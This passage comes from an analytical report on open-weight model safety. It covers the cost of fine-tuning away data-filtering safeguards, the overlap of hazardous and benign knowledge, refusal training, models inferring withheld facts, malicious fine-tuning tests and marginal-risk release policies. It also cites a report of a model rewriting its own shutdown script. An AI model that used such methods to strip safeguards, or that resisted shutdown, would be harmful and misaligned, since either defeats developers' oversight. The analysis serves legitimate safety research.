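Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of attacking the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which are slightly newer than the H100. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four runs and estimate that one run took close to 10 processor-hours, which would cost about 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour. The rule of thumb gives a similar figure. Multiplying 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would cost 42 dollars on an H100. If each run instead took 17 hours, it would cost 170 dollars.

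They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars if suitable data is readily available. Even then, "reverse" is too strong, because the 50-dollar attack restored only part of the missing knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still had less of it than the unfiltered model.

The next table compares the costs of the attacks, all calculated with the H100 prices. It includes the masking method of Shilov and colleagues, which confines knowledge of a subject to removable parts of the model.

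| Protection | Parameters | Tokens used | Time on one H100 | Computing cost | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2 seconds | 0.2 cents | Prediction of medical papers |
| Filtering and suppression, medicine | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 38 seconds | 4 cents | Prediction of medical papers |
| Masking, biology | 254 million | 92 million | 7 minutes | 46 cents | Prediction of biology text |
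| Filtering, hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 10 hours | $42 | Part of the knowledge |
| Filtering, viral proteins | 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 12–20 hours | $47–79 | Nearly all the lost performance |

The costs in the table can't be used to rank the defences. O'Brien and colleagues' attack cost about 1,000 times as much as the one on the suppressed medical model, but their model was nearly seven times as large, and they fixed the length of the attack in advance instead of stopping once the model had caught up. All the attacks cost very little compared with building the model. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 15,600 processor-hours to train one of their models, which would cost about 62,000 dollars at the same rental price.

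### Whether bigger models cost more to restore

All these models are small, so it matters a great deal how the compute needed for recovery changes with size. Larger models need more compute per token, so recovery takes more compute even if the number of tokens stays the same. The studies disagree about whether recovery takes a growing or shrinking share of pretraining as models get larger.

Rathi and Radford found that the share needed to restore what was removed shrank as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found that it grew, and they note the conflict. A third study, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), found no trend. Its 12 models, of 20 million to 300 million parameters, were trained without documents on astronomy, on the programming language Rust, or in Chinese. When the missing documents were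 returned, 11 of the 12 regained half the lost accuracy with 1.9 to 7.5 per cent as much of that text as they would have needed starting from scratch.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared recovery with different baselines. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionately more pretraining text, so if every model needed the same number of tokens to recover, those tokens would be a smaller share of pretraining for larger models. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so their share rises whenever the number of recovery tokens does. The third study compared recovery with learning the subject from scratch, rather than measuring it as a share of pretraining.

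Glarou and Jaggi's results can suggest that larger suppressed models are either harder or easier to restore, depending on whether recovery is measured in tokens or as a share of pretraining. They used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, so larger models had more pretraining. From their smallest suppressed model to their largest, the tokens needed for recovery rose more than fivefold, from 0.39 million to 2.09 million, but fell from 0.017 to 0.010 per cent of pretraining. With filtering alone, the number of tokens fell slightly and the share fell more than tenfold.

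Whether larger models need more or less training to regain what was removed depends on the choice of measure. Larger models learn faster from each example, but filtering also leaves them further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Maiwald and colleagues expected the faster learning to outweigh the wider gap, but found the opposite. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* separated the two effects by comparing models that started equally far from the right answer. In that comparison, the training needed fell by almost half for every tenfold increase in size.

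The evidence for a growing share is also weaker for the largest model. In the protein study, the number of tokens needed clearly rose between 150 million and 650 million parameters. The ranges for 650 million and 3 billion overlap, so the 3-billion-parameter model may have needed no more tokens than the 650-million-parameter one. The mutation test gives some support for a continued rise, from 0.13–0.26 billion tokens to 0.26–0.39 billion.

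The cost of recovery in a large model depends on whether the number of tokens needed stays fixed or grows with pretraining. Suppose a suppressed model had a trillion parameters and was trained, like Glarou and Jaggi's, on 20 tokens per parameter. If recovery still took 2.09 million tokens, the computing would cost roughly 41 dollars, which would deter nobody. If it took the same share of pretraining as in their largest model, it would cost roughly 40,000 dollars, which would deter many individuals but not a well-funded group. The existing experiments are too small to show which figure is closer.

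The amount of data needed to restore removed knowledge depends on how long a model has trained, as well as on its size. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* withheld the capitals of countries from two models with 7 billion parameters and restored them at six points during training. At the fourth point, the models needed 15 and 22 per cent of the tokens that learning the capitals from scratch would have taken. By the sixth, they needed 1.8 and 1.1 per cent. A model that has learned a great deal about everything else can apparently learn a few missing facts from very little data, which is a bad sign for filtering in leading models. However, a country's capital is much simpler to learn than a laboratory technique.

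### Data and skill as the real obstacles

Defenders of filtering can accept that computing is cheap and still argue that R is high. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They infer that a suitable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. If they are right, the $50 of computing is a negligible part of R.

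This estimate is only a rough guide to what an attacker would pay. The 200,000 dollars covered three subjects and paid for writing thousands of exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects the attack's success. Once someone has assembled a good dataset, others can copy it for free.

How scarce the data is depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, but they warn that this may not be true for other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi's attack used public medical papers, which quickly restored the model's ability to predict other such papers but helped much less with exam questions. This gives the defenders some support, because text that is easy to find may not teach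 what the attacker most wants to know.

An attacker may also be able to restore some of the lost capability with data that no filter would remove. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed only 33 per cent. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one remained behind. O'Brien and colleagues saw no recovery when they fine-tuned on Wikipedia, but that text had little to do with the missing subject.

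The protein study is more encouraging about restricting data at the source. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing some virus families did little harm to predictions about the others. This suggests that a model needs data on a particular family to predict it well, so controlling access to data on a few dangerous families might work. Access would be hard to control for sequences that are already public.

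Restoring what was removed doesn't always take carefully chosen data, either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only 3 per cent of the usual Rust documents, then continued on the ordinary, unfiltered mixture. The model regained half its lost accuracy on Rust terms with 2.1 per cent of the tokens an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. Its ability to write working code returned more slowly. At first, 18 per cent of its attempts at Rust functions compiled (were valid enough to turn into a program), compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. After a further 13 per cent of its training tokens, 37 per cent compiled, compared with 41 per cent for the unfiltered model. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a practical skill, though code that compiles may still not do what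 it is meant to.

There is less evidence about how much skill these attacks require, since experts ran all of them. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. Choosing the settings takes some care. Glarou and Jaggi found that the wrong training speed made an attack slower or stopped it from succeeding within the limit. But one full-length trial on their largest model would cost about 8 cents, so a beginner could try a hundred settings for about 8 dollars. AI models can also increasingly do this work, as Inkling did when it fine-tuned itself.

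Judging the result is probably harder than running the training. The researchers had an unfiltered model to compare against and exams with known answers. Someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of a dangerous pathogen may have neither, and a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one to a non-expert. They might need an expert to check the answers, and an expert may have less need for the model.

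### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could measure R properly by requiring attackers to do every step of the restoration, including finding or writing their own training data. A developer would train a model close in size to the leading ones, with a harmless but difficult subject, such as a specialised branch of engineering, filtered out of its training data. Separate teams would then try to restore the subject with budgets of, say, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, without access to the removed documents or the unfiltered model. Some teams would be machine-learning specialists and others beginners, and some teams of each kind would include an expert in the missing subject.

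The final test would be a long task, such as designing a device, diagnosing why it fails and correcting the design. Each team would record its computing, spending on data and hours of labour. The developer would also need an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison, which could double the cost of the experiment. Training with removable modules, as Roland and colleagues did, might avoid this extra cost by producing both versions in a single run. If a team of beginners restored the missing ability for 1,000 dollars, filtering would offer little protection to a leaked base model. If the specialists failed with 100,000 dollars, O'Brien and colleagues would have good evidence that the need for data and expertise protects the model even when the need for computing doesn't.

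## Can dangerous ability be separated from general ability?

Filtering and suppression rest on the assumption that danger lies in specific knowledge, which a developer can leave out while keeping the model's other abilities. If an attacker doesn't need that knowledge, making it harder to restore won't stop them.

Someone who misuses a model may rely on its knowledge, its skill or its willingness to help. Knowledge is what the model can recall, such as how long a virus survives in air. Skill is the ability to do a kind of work, such as finding security flaws in a program. Willingness is the tendency to do what the user asks even when the result is harmful, such as writing a fake letter from someone's bank.

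Most misuse involves all three, but in very different proportions. Any model that can write a polite business letter has the skill and nearly all the knowledge for the bank scam, so its refusal is the only obstacle. A model willing to help with a pathogen may still know too little to be useful. Filtering is therefore most likely to work against misuse that depends on specialised knowledge.

### Knowledge has neighbours

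Unlearning dangerous knowledge tends to damage harmless knowledge too. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to shared vocabulary and patterns of reasoning. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) mapped the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, just before it answered questions. On this map, 43 per cent of ordinary virology questions fell inside the region that held 90 per cent of the hazardous biology questions from the WMDP benchmark.

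This overlap may explain why broad filters work better than narrow ones. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering can give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes a niche topic. When a filter removes only a niche topic, the remaining text on related topics probably contains much of the same information. A developer can widen the filter, but then the model loses more harmless knowledge.

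Separation seems to improve as models grow. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while the gap on retained subjects stayed small. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general language from virology papers, which it could also learn from other text. A larger model also learns things that only virology papers contain.

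Exam scores can overstate how well dangerous ability has been separated from general ability, because a wrong answer may be less safe than a refusal. When Lee and colleagues asked hazardous biology questions without answer options, a model treated with the unlearning method RMU got only 8.4 per cent right. But at least one of three AI judges found usable detail, such as procedures or quantities, in 13.8 per cent of its responses. On the 142 questions whose correct answers contained such detail, the figure was 38.7 per cent. The judges didn't check whether the detail was accurate, so some of it may have been useless.

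### When the attacker supplies the document

A filtered model lacks some dangerous facts but can still read and use them when they are supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this when they tested theirs with summaries of biology papers.

O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that anyone who can find a dangerous document with a search tool could read it without a model, so the model probably adds little. The counter-argument is that a person without training may not know what to search for, which of two conflicting papers to trust, or how to adapt a method to different equipment. A model that can explain a technical paper and answer follow-up questions might supply some of that expertise, even on a subject missing from its training data.

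The experiment can't settle this disagreement because the researchers wanted questions that non-experts would find hard without the summary and trivial with it. A filtered model that answers them has only matched a lay reader who has the summary, which is consistent with the reply. To support the counter-argument, the model would have to do something that reader couldn't, such as notice a step the paper leaves out.

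O'Brien and colleagues also didn't test a model that searches the web for itself. They gave the model the right passage each time, and they hadn't trained their models to act as agents. They cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which models with search tools often behaved unsafely, but that result concerns what models are willing to do, not how far a search engine can make up for missing knowledge. None of the other filtering experiments described earlier included a search agent, which is a serious gap now that many assistants can browse.

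This weakness can be useful to a developer that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model, only for trusted users, to a library of sensitive papers. A thief who copied the weights would get the filtered model without the library.

### Why cybersecurity is the hard case

Attackers and defenders do much of the same work in cybersecurity, so a filter can remove less without also removing what defenders need. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, divides work on a software flaw into phases. Analysis means explaining what the flaw is and what causes it. A proof of concept then shows that the flaw is real. For one flaw in PHP, a programming language common on websites, the proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool, which gives an attacker no further ability. An exploit uses a flaw to get something an attacker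 wants, such as unauthorised access.

A defender has to understand a software flaw to repair it, and can use a proof of concept to check the repair. An attacker needs the same understanding and then has to write the exploit. Writing the exploit is harder, but it is still largely programming, which means reading unfamiliar code, understanding how a computer uses memory, and trying again when an attempt fails. A developer could remove published exploits from the training data, but removing programming would ruin the model for one of its main uses.

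Even the exploits would be hard to filter out. *CyberDualEval* notes that public code collections often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a filter couldn't rely on those labels. Many lessons in secure programming also explain an attack to help prevent it.

The 2026 experiments on cybersecurity don't settle whether dangerous ability can be separated from general ability. Roland and colleagues gave the subject its own removable module in GRAM, trained on roughly 40 million tokens of academic security papers, while the core of the model learned from ordinary code. Without the module, the model was worse at predicting security papers, but the researchers didn't test whether it could still find or exploit a flaw. Removing a module raised errors mainly on a small number of specialised words, as one would expect if the security module held the field's terms and facts while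 the programming skill stayed in the core.

The same experiment isolated the programming language Lisp, so one language may be separable from programming in general. That wouldn't help much here, because the skill of finding flaws carries over between languages. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that where dangerous and useful abilities overlap substantially, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method".

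Lee and colleagues also tried their method on cybersecurity, where it preserved more useful ability than unlearning or ordinary refusal training did for the same reduction in hazardous answers. But the method teaches the model when to refuse, so the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights.

Thinking Machines used cybersecurity as its main example of misuse in July 2026. It cited Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws and written working exploits without human guidance. The company is researching whether filtering or later training can reduce dangerous abilities that "depend on specialized knowledge", and calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". If writing exploits depends mostly on general programming skill, these methods might not work for cybersecurity, even if they reduce abilities that depend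 on specialized knowledge.

### Why filtering doesn't teach refusal

Filtering the training data does little to make an assistant less willing to help with harmful requests. Even if filtering removed every example of someone helping a criminal, the assistant could still learn to comply from harmless examples. Post-training teaches a model to do what people ask, and this habit extends to harmful requests unless safety training teaches the model to refuse them. An early version of Llama 2-Chat, for example, wrote a scam email when asked.

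The experiments on toxic text are consistent with this account. O'Brien and colleagues describe two teams that filtered out toxic or harmful text and then gave their models safety training. Both found that these models were sometimes easier to trick with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. As described earlier, filtering also did not reliably protect one team's models against fine-tuning.

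Dangerous knowledge may help a model refuse well. Lee and colleagues' method, Token Inoculation, puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during further training. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company running the model never adds the marker for the public.

Token Inoculation cut Qwen2.5-14B's score on hazardous biology from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, while the model's average on biology, virology and non-science exams fell only from 79.7 to 74.2. Training on refusals alone cut the hazardous biology score to 1.9 per cent, but the exam average dropped to 47.9 because the model refused many harmless questions. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 after Token Inoculation.

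Lee and colleagues then varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30 to 100 per cent. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54.

This can be reconciled with Rathi and Radford's finding that a token-filtered assistant learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered one. Their assistant only had to recognise medicine as a whole, and unfamiliar words are enough for that. Lee and colleagues' models had to distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology, which takes some understanding of both.

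Token Inoculation would be a poor choice for a base model that might leak. Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who hold the weights, because such attackers could remove the refusals and find all the knowledge intact. A developer confident it can keep its weights secure might reasonably prefer a model that has the knowledge and refuses precisely, but one that plans to publish the weights has more reason to keep the knowledge out of the model.

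### Working out what the developer left out

Filtering could also fail if a model infers a removed fact from the text that remains. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, and there is evidence that models can do this with simple facts.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". No single statement identified the place as Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The researchers asked the model which country the place was in or what people ate there. It did consistently better than the baseline, without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models worked out a coin's bias from individual flips and a function's definition from pairs of inputs and outputs.

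This experiment gave the models unusually many hints, about 5,000 statements for each hidden place. Even so, the models never learned some of the functions. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reached a more sceptical conclusion. All the models it tested had only a limited ability to combine facts from training into new ones, even when the related facts appeared next to each other.

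More capable models seem to be better at this. *Connecting the Dots* compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots without showing it any of their conversations. It could then name at least one of the chatbots from sample replies.

Explicit reasoning gives a model another way to recover withheld facts. *REDaCT* (2026), which studies models that reason before they answer, counts unlearning as successful only if the model can't reconstruct the forgotten information in its reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests for this with rules of logic. If a model still knows that A implies B and that B implies C, it can work out that A implies C even after being trained to forget it. Neither paper measures how much a leading model could recover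 after filtering, but developers should probably assume that a fact won't stay hidden if it follows from permitted text in a few steps.

Facts that people had to discover by experiment are harder to infer. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models can plausibly deduce consequences from premises but can't invent the premises. Models trained only on old text offer a rough test, since they lack everything discovered later. Zhang (张, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by *Nature*, describes a model trained only on text written before 1900. It mostly failed, but once, when given observations about how light knocks electrons out of metal, it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea.

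In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write Python programs. With a few examples in the prompt, the models wrote some correct programs, but only single lines or small changes to the examples. One model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with scale and remained far below that of models trained on the modern web.

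These models are much weaker than today's leading systems, so their failures are weak evidence of what a leading system could infer. The Chinese article also reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős and introduced some new ideas in doing so. Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such leaps therefore looks too strong, at least for mathematics. Unlike mathematics, though, work on pathogens may require a laboratory. A model can use reasoning to suggest which of several methods might work, but somebody may still have to try them.

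Leaks in the filter may be a more immediate problem than inference. Levine and colleagues filtered out text from after 1930, yet their model could still produce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. Sorting text by date should be easier than sorting it by danger. When a filtered model produces a withheld fact, that fact may have been in its training data.

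*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a test that could distinguish deriving a result from recalling it. Researchers would remove a known result from a model, along with everything that would let the model recall it, then ask the model to derive the result using only basic tools. An independent program would check the answer, and a correct answer would count only if there were no sign that the model still remembered the result. The test is meant to measure scientific discovery, but it would also show how much a filtered model can work out for itself.

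### How far separation has gone

The table gives the evidence so far for each kind of harm and an experiment that could settle the matter.

| Kind of harm | Separation shown so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Substantial for recall in small models (O'Brien and colleagues); untested with web search | Beginners plan a difficult but harmless laboratory project using search alone, search with a filtered model, or search with an unfiltered one |
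| Misuse of protein models | Partial; filtering weakened predictions about viruses more in larger models, but unevenly across virus families (Maiwald and colleagues) | Tests of protein design, as well as prediction, on fully trained models |
| Misuse of another specialised science | Partial, with medicine as a stand-in and some loss in biology (Glarou and Jaggi) | The same method on a much larger model and a genuinely sensitive subject |
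| Cyberattacks | Only for predicting security papers (Roland and colleagues) | A model trained without exploits fails at *CyberDualEval*'s exploit tasks but still succeeds at analysis |
| Fraud and harassment | None that survives deliberate fine-tuning | A base model that still won't write scams after such fine-tuning but writes ordinary letters well |
| Use of facts that follow from permitted text | None; models have inferred simple hidden facts (*Connecting the Dots*) | The test in *Unlearning as Ablation*, run on a leading reasoning model |

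## Does one more published base model add risk?

A developer preparing to publish a base model can argue that attackers already have others just as good, so keeping the new one private would protect nobody. In the cost formula, O, the price of getting the same ability elsewhere, would already be low, and attackers would pay that price whatever the developer did. The difference that a release makes is its marginal risk:

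**marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the model − risk if it doesn't**

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on this argument when they published models.

### What the argument assumes

Similar test scores aren't enough to show that a release adds little risk. The argument needs four premises:

- Attackers can already obtain a model that is about as good at the harmful task.
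- Nobody can withdraw that model or monitor how people use it.
- The new model is no cheaper to run and no easier to retrain or use.
- The tests compare what a skilled attacker could get out of each model once its safeguards are gone.

The right baseline is therefore the most an attacker could do with weights that are already public and ordinary tools such as search engines. A hosted model is a poor baseline even if it is more capable, because its developer can refuse requests and close accounts. A model that another company has only announced is also a poor baseline, because two companies with equally capable models could each excuse their own release by pointing to the other's plans, and both would publish. Thinking Machines judged Inkling's added risk against open-weight models that already existed. It released Inkling on 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot AI announced the much larger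 Kimi K3.

A new model can add risk by being cheaper to use, even if it scores no higher than existing models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared the cost of hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. That difference would matter a great deal to an attacker who expects to fail many times before succeeding.

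### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate possible harm mainly by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but an attacker can change it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and later worst-case tests follow the same idea.

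They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning, good data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model further with OpenAI's best methods. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity.

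The comparison models were three open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. The biology tests used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. The table shows how the maliciously trained versions of gpt-oss did.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
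| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
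| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

On questions about biological threats that required long answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The maliciously trained model scored higher than the approximate expert score of 20 per cent, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The maliciously trained gpt-oss most clearly beat other open models on the test of unpublished procedures. Experts with doctorates wrote these procedures from their own laboratory work and chose ones that nobody could find online, so a model couldn't do well just by remembering web pages. The ordinary gpt-oss, without malicious training, also beat the other open models on this test. These results are the study's best evidence that the release added to what open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues judged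 the addition small, partly because they hadn't given the other open models the same training and so had probably underestimated them.

The cybersecurity half of the study gives little evidence about marginal risk, because Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. The case for release there rested on gpt-oss's low absolute ability. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and extra training in hacking didn't fix these problems.

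Wallace and colleagues write that two results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. First, the worst version of the model was mostly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of risk. For biology, that level means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. Second, on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The paper also lists reasons the worst version might be more capable than these tests showed, including small training sets and simple tools.

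### Later tests of open models

Thinking Machines asked whether publishing Inkling would add "material incremental risk" beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. Its staff tested what the model knew about dangerous subjects and whether it could use that knowledge. Four outside organisations also tested it, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which covered deception and sabotage. The testing also included a fine-tuning study to look for the worst case. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

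Thinking Machines also considered whether the model would make an existing harmful ability easier to use, which Wallace and colleagues had not. Its next release shows why this matters. Inkling-Small scores 40 on a general index of ability and Inkling scores 41, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), but the smaller model can run on one high-end processor instead of four. Comparing only their scores would miss that more people can run the smaller model. The wider access probably made little difference in this case, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is similar in size to Inkling-Small and has the same score, was already public.

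Inkling's general scores make the company's conclusion plausible. For example, it scored 63.8 per cent on a test of command-line work, while GLM-5.2, already public for a month, scored 82.7 per cent. But the model card from Thinking Machines Lab gives no results for the versions with refusals suppressed, so outsiders can't check how close Inkling came to the most dangerous open models.

Kimi K3 would have had more trouble passing the same comparison. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested the model's hacking ability shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. On 41 real browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking until then. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the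 leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Kimi K3 increased what attackers could do with public weights, though it was well behind the closed models. It never gained full control of the browser software, which the leading models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The evaluators ran only a few tests, which they call preliminary. They didn't report training the model for hacking, so an attacker who did might get better results. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found it substantially more reliable over long hacking sessions than earlier open models.

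The release also had political effects. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the release prompted the industry's July open letter, and the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of copying American models through distillation. Because of the release, another developer's model that was as good at hacking as Kimi K3 could pass a comparison with public models in August, although it would have failed one in June.

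DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of the August version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that Concordia designed and ran the tests and that DeepSeek could not change the findings. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma* (2026) reports that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas tested. That would suggest a low marginal risk, but Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes the testing as black-box, meaning that the testers could send the model requests but not retrain it. The assessment was also published in November, three months after the model's release and too late to influence that decision.

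### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were 4–7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. CAISI (2026), the American institute, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a closed model released six months earlier.

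The newest estimate, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports that the gap "has broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model. Moonshot AI posted K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), so the delay was about five months. A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. On one general index, K3.1 Pro scored 46 or 47, 11 or 12 points below the leading closed models.

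If the gap between closed and open models stays the same, a leading company that kept its best model private would make attackers wait roughly four to seven months for a model with similar hacking ability. Withholding a model that only matches the best open one would cause no such delay. Publishing a base model as capable as the best closed models therefore adds much more risk than publishing another mid-range open one.

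### Small steps and a rising total

The main objection to judging each model by the risk it adds is that every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 per cent, and that developers may publish any model that adds no more than half a percentage point. Six companies each publish a model that adds 0.4 points. Every release passes, and each company can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have made little difference, but together the six models raise the yearly chance of an attack to 3.4 per cent.

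Something like this appears to be happening with hacking. AISI's December results show open and closed models improving together, with a steady gap between them. In August, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only. By November, anybody could download a model that matched it on those three tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written after the July letter, reports that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

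Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push ability to high or critical levels without any single large jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. An absolute threshold sets a level of danger that no published model may exceed, whatever else is available. In the invented example, a ceiling of 2 per cent would allow two releases and stop the third, because it would raise the chance of an attack to 2.2 per cent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers decide how open to be on the basis of demonstrated safety, not precedent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for compulsory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

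A ceiling works less well once somebody has ignored it. If the third company publishes anyway, a fourth company that publishes an equally dangerous model adds almost no risk, so stopping it would sacrifice the benefits of openness for very little safety. But if the fourth company were exempt, one careless developer could lift the ceiling for everybody. The exemption is easier to defend if the fourth model is no cheaper or easier to misuse than the third, and if the third has already been copied so widely that nobody could remove it.

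DeepSeek briefly published a policy that combines the two standards. According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company compares each new model with both the strongest open model and frontier closed models. According to Zhao (赵, 2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, it makes these comparisons separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

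| Ability in a given area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| At or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Additional analysis against fixed "red lines", and committee approval |
| At or above the closed frontier | The same, with a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek's policy deals with most of the accumulation problem, because any model that would raise the level of publicly available ability has to pass an absolute test. Its weakness is in the lowest category, where a model slightly weaker than the strongest open model can be released after an ordinary evaluation, even if that strongest model is already too dangerous. DeepSeek posted the policy on 3 December 2026, and it was gone from the company's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026),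 a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), so it is unclear whether the policy is in force.

### Testing the base itself

All these tests used models that had already gone through post-training. OpenAI started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which made sense because it never published the base model. A developer that plans to publish its base model has to judge how well these results apply to that model.

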